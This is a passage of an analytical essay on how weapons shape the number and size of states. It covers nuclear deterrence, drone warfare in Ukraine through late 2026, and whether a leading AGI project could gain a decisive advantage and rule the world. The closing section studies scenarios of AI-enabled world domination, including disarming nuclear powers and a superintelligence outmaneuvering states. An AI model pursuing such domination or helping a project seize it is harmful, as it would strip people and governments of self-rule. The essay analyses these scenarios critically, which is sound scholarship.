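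The number of states exaggerates how many were fully independent. Both superpowers kept bases and garrisons in allied countries, an arrangement Herz called "bipolar territoriality." Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but both countries remained separate states. James Schlesinger, later the American secretary of defense, saw a "partial disintegration of the traditional nation-state system" in Europe (Schlesinger (1967), in *European Security and the Nuclear Threat Since 1945*). Orwell's forecast was fairly accurate for Europe until 1989 if one counts blocs instead of states. It was less accurate elsewhere, because India, Indonesia, Egypt and many other new states commanded their own armies and joined neither bloc.

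Herz changed his mind in the 1960s. The journal that published *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz 1968) told its readers that he "handsomely retracts" some of his earlier ideas. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality." One sign, according to Stirk, was that long-range missiles had made foreign bases less important, so a superpower had less reason to control other countries' land. But Herz still thought it was almost too late for territoriality to recover, and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than a larger political union. He described many of the new states as "synthetic and nonviable units," but nearly all of them still exist.

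### How deterrence protects borders

Herz originally assumed that a state protects its people by keeping enemy weapons out. A state can also protect them by deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening harm that the attacker will not accept. In his 1978 article on the offense-defense balance, Robert Jervis wrote that the result of nuclear weapons was "the equivalent of the primacy of defence."

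Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that military victory no longer keeps the winner safe. In earlier wars, a country usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons, a country can lose on the battlefield and still destroy the winner. Jervis expected the great powers to avoid war with each other. He also expected existing borders to become easier to keep, because a state usually cares more about its own territory than an attacker does, which makes the defender's threat to run terrible risks easier to believe.

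Nuclear weapons can favor the defender even though there is no physical defense against them. A nuclear missile loses almost no strength with distance, so it can strike any city on earth, but it cannot occupy a city or collect its taxes. A conqueror still needs an army, and if that army succeeds, the defender may retaliate with nuclear weapons.

If the ordinary costs of war are left out, an attack makes sense only if:

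value of the territory > chance of nuclear retaliation × cost of that retaliation

Suppose an attacker values a province at 10 and its own capital at 2,000. Seizing the province is then not worthwhile if the chance of losing the capital to retaliation is above 0.5%. But retaliating would also put the defender's own cities at risk. The defender might accept that risk to save its capital, but almost certainly not over a border village, so the chance of retaliation for seizing the village is close to zero. Deterrence therefore protects a state's existence much better than it protects every part of its frontier.

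Retaliation also requires a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive the enemy's first attack. Britain, for example, has kept at least one submarine armed with nuclear missiles hidden at sea since 1969. In Jervis's view, a state that can certainly destroy an enemy's main cities gains little from more warheads. If so, economies of scale matter less than they did with siege guns. A state must be able to afford a second-strike force, but once it has one, a rival ten times its size has no great advantage.

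### Israel, North Korea and Ukraine

Small and poor nuclear states are an imperfect test of this argument because most had other protection as well. Israel probably had its first nuclear devices by 1967, when it had fewer than three million people. Egypt and Syria still attacked it in 1973 but, as the argument would predict, they sent their armies into territory that Israel had occupied six years earlier and not into Israel itself. But Egypt's army also had little hope of advancing far beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles, and Israel had survived the war of 1948 without nuclear weapons.

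Nuclear weapons have not prevented attacks on Israel's cities and towns. Hamas killed about 1,200 people in October 2023, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles in June 2025 after Israel began bombing it. Neither gained lasting control of any territory, but Israel's army and its alliance with the United States could explain that just as well as its nuclear weapons could.

North Korea shows that Orwell overestimated how expensive the bomb would be. Its economy is about one-sixtieth the size of South Korea's, yet it tested a nuclear device in 2006 and a missile with intercontinental range in 2017. It is less clear that these weapons saved it, because the front line between the two Koreas had hardly moved since 1953, and North Korea already had an alliance with China and enough artillery to devastate much of Seoul. North Korean officials often cite Iraq and Libya, whose governments fell after foreign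 attacks in 2003 and 2011, as reasons to keep nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that nuclear weapons may protect a government from overthrow, but neither Iraq nor Libya permanently lost its independence to a conqueror.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union. In 1993 the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because it could not otherwise defend itself against Russia. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, launched a full invasion in 2022, and held about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025.

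He may have been right, but keeping the warheads would not have given Ukraine a working deterrent immediately. Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine would have needed its own control system and a way to maintain the warheads, and Russia might have attacked before either was ready. Kazakhstan and Belarus also gave up the weapons on their soil, and Russia has not annexed land from them, although Belarus is closely tied to Moscow.

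The war in Ukraine also shows that nuclear weapons can help an attacker. The United States and its allies armed Ukraine but did not send troops to fight, largely because they feared nuclear war with Russia. But Russia's arsenal neither made the Ukrainians surrender nor stopped them from invading Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and holding part of it for months. Cederman and colleagues see Russia's difficulties as a reminder that nationalism and international norms make large-scale conquest very hard.

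India and Pakistan have fought several times since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In May 2025 they attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and drones for four days, and the line between them did not move. Wars between nuclear states still happen, but so far no nuclear state has lost a large part of its territory in one.

### States without the bomb

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States has promised to defend about thirty others. That leaves some 150 states with neither nuclear weapons nor a firm promise of protection from a nuclear-armed country.

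One explanation for the survival of small states is a norm against conquest. The political scientist Mark Zacher found in 2001 that wars over territory moved borders about 80% of the time before 1945 and about 30% of the time afterward. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. No member of the United Nations has permanently lost its independence to a conqueror.

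Fifty countries signed the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force against another state's territory, three weeks before the first nuclear test, so the bomb cannot have produced the norm's main legal text. The norm also has limits. Dan Altman, another political scientist, showed in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare since 1945 but that states still seized small areas, often hoping the victim would not fight to get them back. Places that most governments do not recognize as states have less protection. In September 2023 Azerbaijan conquered Nagorno-Karabakh, which had governed itself and kept its own army for about thirty years, and nearly all of its roughly 100,000 Armenians fled. In January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return as president, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a US ally.

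Nationalism and decolonization explain most of the new states, since a norm against conquest can only preserve states that already exist. The Second World War had weakened Britain, France and the Netherlands, and nationalist movements made their colonies more expensive to hold. Some of these movements fought with rifles and mines, the cheap weapons that Orwell thought favored the weak. Many others won independence with little fighting. In 1964, the new governments in Africa agreed to keep the colonial borders, which removed one common reason for war between them.

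Some states also survived because a superpower protected them. South Korea would probably have fallen in 1950 without American troops, and Cuba might not have survived as a communist state without Soviet support. But this protection varied widely, and it cannot explain the survival of states that neither superpower cared much about.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore offer a more general explanation in *The Size of Nations* (2003). A large country spreads the cost of government and defense over more taxpayers. It also contains people who want different things from their government, and more of them live far from the capital or disagree with its policies. In a simplified version of their model, people are spread evenly along a line, with the capital in the middle of each country:

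cost per person = *F* ÷ *s* + *d* × *s* ÷ 4

Here *s* is the country's population, *F* is the fixed cost of running a state, and *d* measures how quickly dissatisfaction rises with distance from the capital. The cost is lowest when:

*s* = 2 × √(*F* ÷ *d*)

The table uses invented values, with *d* equal to 1. In the last column, peace has made defense much cheaper and so reduced the fixed cost of a state from 100 to 25.

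| Population (millions) | Cost per person, *F* = 100 | Cost per person, *F* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 40 | 12.5 | 10.6 |

The best size for a state falls from 20 million people to 10 million. Open trade has a similar effect, as Lake and O'Mahony also argued. A firm in Singapore that can sell to the whole world gains less from belonging to a larger state.

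The theory is better at explaining why small states can prosper than at explaining when most of them appeared. India and many African countries put up high trade barriers soon after independence, so access to world markets can hardly have been their main reason for leaving an empire. The theory fits the Baltic states better, because they quickly opened their economies after leaving the Soviet Union in 1991.

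Nuclear weapons may have helped all these states indirectly by preventing a third world war, whose winners might have redrawn the map. This is plausible but impossible to test. The weapons' direct effect on the number of states is small compared with that of nationalism and the end of empires.

### Could one side disarm the other?

Jervis's argument depends on second-strike forces surviving, and some strategists have always doubted that they would. In the 1950s, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was not automatic and would take "sustained intelligent effort." He gave the example of forces based close to the enemy.

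Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue that technology has made the problem worse. In a 2017 article they estimated the chance that one warhead would destroy a hardened missile silo. For an American missile launched from a submarine, it had risen from 9% in 1985 to 80%, mainly because of better accuracy. If each of 200 silos faces two such warheads, and each warhead's success is independent of the other's, the number of silos that survive is:

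1985: 200 × 0.91² = 166

2017: 200 × 0.20² = 8

Eight missiles could still destroy eight cities, and the calculation leaves out submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press reply that satellites, drones and other sensors make these easier to find too. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), they conclude that the great powers keep competing because no arsenal is safe forever. In 2007, Oelrich had judged from the deployment of American forces that their most demanding mission was a disarming first strike against Russia.

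Leaders might not risk such a strike, since even a president who believed it had a 95% chance of complete success would face a 5% chance of losing cities. Jervis's logic therefore holds fairly well between the largest nuclear powers, but less well for North Korea, whose smaller force is easier to find and destroy. If tracking mobile missiles becomes much easier, perhaps with the help of AI, only large and rich states may be able to afford a secure deterrent, and the advantage of size would return.

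China has behaved as if Lieber and Press were right. For decades it kept a small arsenal, but by early 2025 it had about 600 warheads, nearly twice as many as five years earlier. It had also built more than 300 new silos. Russia and the United States still had almost 90% of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

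### Deudney's case for world institutions

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks the scientists of 1945 were right about the danger, even though the world did not unite. In an interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney 2016), he argues that nuclear weapons make some form of world government necessary while blocking the usual way of creating a government, in which one group became strong enough to subdue the others in its region. Nuclear weapons make it easier for states to destroy one another but much harder for them to conquer one another. The world as a whole also lacks an outside enemy to unite against, which farming states near the steppe had.

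Deudney distinguishes world government from a world state. He wants states to place binding restraints on each other, with fewer weapons and slower procedures for using them. His book *Bounding Power* (2007) raises the possibility of giving an international agency part of the launch codes, so that no state could fire its missiles alone. Unlike Einstein's plan, this would leave existing states in place without creating a single army strong enough to rule them.

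Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, treats the arms control treaties of the Cold War as partial steps in this direction and blames governments for abandoning them. He does not regard deterrence as a solution, because accidents, crises or irrational leaders could defeat it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence against this view. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be about 44%. Deudney once thought that a nuclear attack would shock states into reform, but by 2016 he feared that it might lead to more arms races and attacks.

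In a 2019 essay, Craig replied that mutual restraints would not be enough and that only a world state with authority over all other states could remove the danger for good. He also thought that undemocratic nuclear powers would reject Deudney's plan because they would see it as American domination. He recognizes that his own solution faces the same obstacle, since no nuclear power would submit to a world government that a rival controlled.

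## Drones and the cost of holding ground since 2022

The small attack drones that both sides now use in Ukraine mostly help defenders, unlike siege guns, which helped attackers. Many of the drones cost no more than a smartphone, while only rich rulers could afford siege guns in large numbers. The most common kind at the front is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, an uncrewed aircraft with four rotors, a camera and a kilogram or two of explosive. The pilot watches the camera's picture through goggles and steers the drone into a target, usually within about 20 km. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports that in July 2026 one of these drones destroyed a helicopter worth nearly 50,000 times as much.

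Comparing the price of one drone with that of the tank it destroyed leaves out the drones that missed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense research institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view (FPV) drones failed to reach their targets. But even if it takes ten drones at $400 each to destroy a tank, together they cost only $4,000.

### Why movement near the front is deadly

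A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target first. Small ones hover over the front line, and larger fixed-wing ones circle over the roads behind it. Their video goes to screens in a command post. In РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, the Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament Yehor Firsov says the screens constantly show a commander who is moving and where. The commander can then send FPV drones or a bigger drone that drops bombs, or call in artillery. The reconnaissance drone keeps watching after a strike, so survivors can expect another attack.

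By 2025 this danger zone reached 10 to 20 km behind the front on each side. Vehicles seldom last long in it, so soldiers often walk the final few kilometers. Firsov says that Russia attacked in groups of 30 to 50 men early in the war and now uses groups of two to four, who try to slip between Ukrainian positions.

One defense is jamming, which floods the drone's radio frequencies with noise so that the pilot loses the video feed or the controls, often in the last few hundred meters. Pilots respond by changing frequencies. Since 2024 both sides have also flown drones controlled through a thin fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, although the cable adds weight and can snag.

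Another defense is to shoot down the reconnaissance drones. Ukraine downed 24,000 small Russian copter drones in August 2026, or one a day for every 1.5 km of front, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*. Bad weather also protects soldiers. When Russian troops attacked under fog on November 13, Ukraine's drone forces reported hitting 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

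Drones favor the defender mainly because he can stay in a cellar or dugout while the attacker has to cross open ground. The attacker also can't gather a large force without the other side noticing. But drones can also cut off a defender's supplies. In early 2025 Russian drones attacked the main supply road to the Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, which helped drive the troops out.

### Output, casualties and ground in late 2026

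At the end of 2023 Ukraine planned to make about a million drones a year. By July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put output at 10 million a year and the target at 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Firsov estimates that 8 to 9 million of the drones Ukraine makes in 2026 are first-person-view drones (FPVs). Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPVs that year, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Russia's economy is roughly ten times the size of Ukraine's, so the similar figures suggest that economies of scale matter much less for these drones than they did for siege trains. However, foreign money pays for part of Ukraine's production.

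Drones now cause most Russian casualties, by Ukraine's count. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports 302,000 from January to late October. The Ukrainian General Staff's totals in h.ua's *У листопаді 2026 року Росія втратила рекордні 68 104 військових* (2026) imply about 381,000 Russian casualties from all causes by the end of October, so drones caused about four-fifths. This is a rough estimate, because both numbers come from one side and the two counts may use different methods. However, a Western assessment put Russia's November losses at nearly 70,000 killed or seriously wounded, close to Ukraine's figure of 68,104 (i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026)).

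If Ukraine used FPV drones about as fast as it made them, it spent roughly $9,000 on more than twenty drones for each of the 302,000 casualties. The true cost per casualty is probably lower, because many of those drones were meant for vehicles and buildings.

The front has hardly moved despite these losses. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, publishes monthly estimates of the ground each side gains.

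| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground Russia took or consolidated | 140 km² | 197 km² |
| Net change in Russian-held ground | −27 km² | just under +20 km² |
| Russian killed or seriously wounded, by Ukraine's count | 54,400 | 68,104 |

The October figures come from *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (Critical Threats, 2026), and the November figures from *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026). The Black Bird Group, which also maps the war, found that Russia lost 88 km² in November and 257 km² over three months (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each group counts areas where both sides have small parties present. By either count, the changes are tiny compared with the first weeks of the invasion, when Russia took more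 than 100,000 km². Russia was still gaining around 400 km² a month in 2025.

Ukraine has also attacked, and one operation recovered 875 km² in ten months, according to h.ua. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that his army's losses had fallen by a quarter in four months while it was attacking on two fronts (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). Drones therefore do not rule out a successful attack, but at 875 km² every ten months, Ukraine would need more than a century to recover all the land Russia holds. Such a slow war means defense dominates by Fearon's test.

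### Horowitz, Biddle and Calcara

Scholars disagree about how much drones have changed war. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon, calls the present an age of "precise mass." Armies once had to choose between a few accurate, expensive weapons and many cheap, inaccurate ones. He argues that AI, autonomy and cheap manufacturing now let them have many weapons that are both cheap and accurate. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he said recent wars prove that "a change in the character of warfare has occurred."

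*Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024, first published in *War on the Rocks*) adds that accurate weapons have become much more available to weak powers. Its example is the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, whose attacks on Red Sea ships with Iranian-designed drones cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

Stephen Biddle, another American political scientist, argued in the article *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that the war in Ukraine mostly continued older trends. Weapons have been deadly enough since 1917 to destroy any army that moves in the open, and armies have survived by spreading out, using cover and combining infantry with artillery. He noted that Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of the year, yet nobody concluded that the tank was obsolete. He added that attacks in Ukraine with similar weapons had very different results. In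 September 2022, for example, Ukraine retook about 6,000 km² near Kharkiv in under two weeks because Russia had left few troops there.

Later events support part of Biddle's argument. In August 2024, when drones were already plentiful, Ukrainian troops took several hundred square kilometers of the Kursk region within two weeks, again because the defenders were few and unprepared. But Biddle wrote before FPV drones caused most casualties. Armies in Ukraine often cannot move supplies by truck a few kilometers behind the front, as armies in both world wars usually could. This change is larger than he expected, though it has strengthened the defense he described.

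In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and four colleagues tested three common claims about drones: that they favor attackers, let weak states match strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They used evidence from Syria, Libya and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan's drones destroyed much of the Armenian side's armor and artillery. They argued that air war remained a contest between hiding and finding. Drones did well where air defenses were old or badly coordinated, and they needed support from electronic warfare and other forces. In Nagorno-Karabakh, infantry still had to take the decisive town, Shusha, on foot.

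This has held up well for large drones. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktars destroyed many Russian vehicles in the first weeks of 2022, but they became rare over the front once Russia organized its air defenses. Air defenses have more trouble stopping small drones, which fly low and cost far less than an anti-aircraft missile. Calcara and colleagues were right that drones would not make ground easy to take. Their doubt that drones help weak states looks less sound now, at least for land war.

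### Striking at long range

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range drones. Its Geran drones, which it developed from the Iranian Shahed, can fly well over 1,000 km. Russia launched about 1,960 drones at Ukrainian cities in one week around the start of December 2026, according to *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Grenada Chronicle. Ukraine said it was stopping 83% of Russian drones. At that rate, about 330 got through.

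A bomber force that lost 83% of its aircraft in a week would cease to exist, but nobody expects a one-way drone to return. What matters to the attacker is:

cost per arrival = price of one drone ÷ share that get through

If a Geran costs $35,000, a common estimate, each one that gets through costs Russia about $200,000. A Patriot missile, which can shoot one down, costs about $4 million. Ukraine has narrowed this gap with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars, and Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered models. Drapatyi said in December that Ukraine was downing 80% of the jet-powered drones but called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The defender also has to protect every power station and bridge, because the attacker can choose any of them as a target.

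Ukraine has the same advantage when it attacks Russia. It was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August 2026 and planned to reach 1,000 (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). Its attacks on refineries have caused fuel rationing, and Russia, a major oil producer, now imports about 400,000 barrels of fuel a day, according to the commentator Hill (*Ukraine Update*, 2026).

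Like nuclear missiles, long-range drones can hit distant cities but cannot occupy them. In late 2026 Russia and Ukraine were still fighting after years of bombardment.

### AI in guidance and targeting

AI's main use in attack drones is to guide them over the last few hundred meters, where jamming is worst. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks its shape and steers toward it even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI, though the share has probably risen since.

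The effect on cost depends on the price of guidance. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. The table uses the midpoints of Bondar's ranges. The last row also uses an invented price for a simpler module.

| | Price | Success rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone without AI | $400 | 15% | $2,700 |
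| With a $1,500 kit | $1,900 | 75% | $2,500 |
| With a $100 module | $500 | 75% | $670 |

The expensive kit saves little money, but it cuts the number of drones and flights needed for each hit by four-fifths, which helps a country short of trained pilots.

AI also searches video for targets. Ukraine's defense ministry has said its Avengers software finds about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in footage from drones and cameras. In both uses, a person normally still decides what to attack. This software can help attackers as much as defenders. If it lets drones find men in cellars and dugouts, defenders will lose part of their present advantage.

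### What drones could do to the size of states

Like the bastioned fortress, FPV drones make defense strong. The fortress was expensive, which hurt towns that could not pay for it, but FPV drones are fairly cheap, which should help small states. Drones meet most of Quigley's definition of an amateur weapon, since an ordinary person can afford one and learn to fly it in weeks. They also reduce the advantage of a large population. Ukraine's separate drone branch has 2.5% of the army's personnel but accounts for 35% of the targets hit, according to Радіо Свобода's *Сили безпілотних систем*. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population, but it signed up about 29,000 soldiers a month in the first nine months of 2026, fewer than half its reported casualties in November.

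Armed groups can also use drones against their own government, which could favor fragmentation. In Myanmar, rebels with modified commercial drones helped capture many army bases in 2023 and 2024. Their lead lasted about two years, until the army bought drones and jammers, mostly from China, and retook several towns in 2025.

Other parts of drone warfare favor large economies. A workshop can assemble an FPV drone, but most of the motors, batteries and cameras come from China, which has restricted exports of some parts. Few countries can make advanced chips or launch their own satellite networks. Defending cities against long-range drones also takes radars, interceptors and trained crews, and large states can more easily afford these fixed costs.

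Small states that cannot supply these things themselves depend on others. In late 2026, restrictions on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, were hampering Ukraine's air defense (Psaropoulos 2026, *Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km*). Suppliers can also ask for restraint, as President Trump did in September and October when he asked Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries. Hill notes that the attacks paused for two weeks in the second half of October. Drones may therefore help small states keep their territory but leave them less free to decide how to fight.

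Drones have not yet changed the number or size of the world's recognized states. Russia took most of the Ukrainian land it holds in 2014 and early 2022, before either side had FPV drones in large numbers. The nearest exception is the unrecognized state of Nagorno-Karabakh. Drones contributed a great deal to Azerbaijan's victory in 2020, which left Nagorno-Karabakh too weak to resist the final attack in 2023.

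## Would advanced AI bring the world under one power?

Some researchers think advanced AI could bring the whole world under one power, which no earlier weapon has done. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice, even if nobody had planned it. The note presents this as a possibility worth taking seriously and describes itself as work in progress.

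The idea goes back at least to *What is a Singleton?* (2005), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

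Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. His historical evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation-states and international organizations. The trend is real over thousands of years, and Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land. But the world's territorial concentration is only about 0.04 today, and it would be 1 under a single world power. In 1900 the British empire alone contributed about 0.04, so by this measure the trend reversed during the twentieth century.

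Forethought's argument does not rely on the trend and uses no historical cases. It has four premises:

- The first project to build AGI soon uses it to build superintelligence, in a burst of progress that researchers call an intelligence explosion.
- Rivals cannot close the gap in time.
- The project turns its lead into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough to dominate the whole world. This includes disarming the nuclear powers.
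- Whoever controls the project uses this advantage to rule.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be 6%.

The note also assumes that developers can align AGI, that is, make it reliably pursue the goals they choose. The note considers a private company less likely than a government to end up ruling, because the company's government could monitor it and take it over.

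### How much a short lead is worth

Earlier military advantages lasted for years. Prussia needed about seven years to copy enough of Napoleon's methods to help defeat him, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. The American monopoly on the bomb did not lead to world government, partly because the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to fight the preventive war that Russell had considered.

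Leads in AI are shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Neither figure covers models that companies have not released, so the gap between the leading projects could be larger or smaller.

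A lead of three months could still be decisive if progress became much faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that is far superior. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a three-month lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

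Research is only part of the problem, because the leader also has to build things. If two rivals grow at the same rate and one started earlier, then:

leader's advantage = 2 ^ (lead ÷ time it takes output to double)

| Time for output to double | Leader's advantage with a 93-day lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | 10,000 times |

Ukraine's drone production has doubled about every nine months since the end of 2023, one of the fastest military expansions of recent years. At that pace, a 93-day lead gives an advantage of only about 25%. Software can spread much faster because a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it has. Forethought's second premise is therefore much easier to believe for AI research and cyberattacks than for armies, unless robots learn to build factories very quickly.

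A short lead can have lasting effects if the leader uses it before it ends. The small German states that disappeared during Napoleon's wars, for example, never returned after he lost his lead. Forethought suggests that a leading AI project could likewise stop its rivals from catching up, through sabotage, persuasion or force.

### Disarming the nuclear powers

Nuclear deterrence is the greatest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into control of the world. Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, 2025) that AGI could overcome deterrence only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. He considers both unlikely.

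A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. It would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If 1,000 independent steps all had to work and each worked 99.9% of the time, the plan would succeed only 37% of the time. Even at 99.99%, it would fail about one time in ten.

Governments can also make their nuclear weapons harder to find or disable. Fearon suggests more decoys, stricter separation of nuclear command systems from outside networks, and printed tables of random codes. Randomness helps because an AI can't deduce a launcher's position if a general chose it by tossing a coin in private. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could hide missile submarines in Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy ships.

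The chance of success that an attacker would need depends on the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

smallest prize = (cost of the attack + chance of failure × cost of retaliation) ÷ chance of success

The table uses invented values of 10 for the cost of the attack and 2,000 for the cost of retaliation.

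| Chance of success | Smallest prize worth a first strike |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18,100 |
| 50% | 2,020 |
| 90% | 233 |
| 99% | 30 |

Even a 99% chance of success would not justify a strike to gain a province worth 10. But a leader who valued ruling the world at 1,000 would find the strike worthwhile at 67%. Deterrence is therefore weaker against someone who could come to rule the world, although few leaders would trust an estimate of 67% for an operation that nobody had ever tried.

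The paper contrasts this standoff with a race to AGI, which it assumes would leave the winner completely dominant and the loser unable to retaliate. But that is the point in dispute, because a country that lost the race would still have its missiles, and the winner would have to find a way to disarm it.

A perfect defense looks even harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) shows one reason, using a model of missile attacks on a warship. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of success, one missile in ten gets through on average. That is one hit from 10 missiles but 100 hits from 1,000, so the attacker gains when both sides expand their forces equally. In a nuclear war, the state firing missiles in retaliation would have this advantage. Fearon adds that a country could send bombs by underwater drone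 or smuggle them in like illegal drugs.

The main weakness in this reasoning is that states may not have time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found a way to track such submarines, replacing them could take decades. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could quickly destroy nuclear weapons and their command systems. Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken a state's present forces but expects the state to respond. His case is strong for large nuclear powers that have time to prepare, but weaker for North Korea or any state that faces new methods of attack every few weeks.

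### Rivals who see it coming

Other states would have a reason to balance against the leader in AI before it became too strong. Forethought itself says that other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential chipmaking equipment, until the leader gave them access to its model. It thinks such pressure would be less likely to work against a group of governments whose countries contained the whole chip supply chain.

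*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, if they thought their country's survival was at stake. This danger exists whether or not Fearon is right about first strikes. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and a mistaken fear of losing their deterrent could lead them to attack first.

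A state falling behind might also hand its launch decisions to machines. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand," to order retaliation if its leaders died. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such systems could again appeal to weaker states. They would make conquest more dangerous, but also make accidental war more likely.

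Qin's history shows that balancing can fail without any new weapon. Forethought thinks a superintelligence could also outmaneuver other states without using force. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that any message could persuade officials or soldiers to act against their core interests. But bribes and rumors were enough for Qin to weaken the alliances against it.

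### Intelligence and speed in battle

Weisiger, a political scientist, doubts that superior intelligence would win wars easily, even without nuclear weapons. Armies try to be unpredictable. If an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender tosses a coin to decide which to guard, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will meet the defender half the time. Germany's plan against France in 1940 was brilliant, but French and British generals could have cut off the attackers if they had understood it sooner. An AI might identify the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

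Speed could matter more, for example in directing swarms of drones that overwhelm a local defense. But opponents adapt, as both armies in Ukraine have done with jammers and nets. Each side also destroys the other's equipment quickly, so Weisiger thinks that how fast a country can replace its machines would limit what AI could achieve. Fearon similarly argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, and thousands of decisions on which people and organizations disagree.

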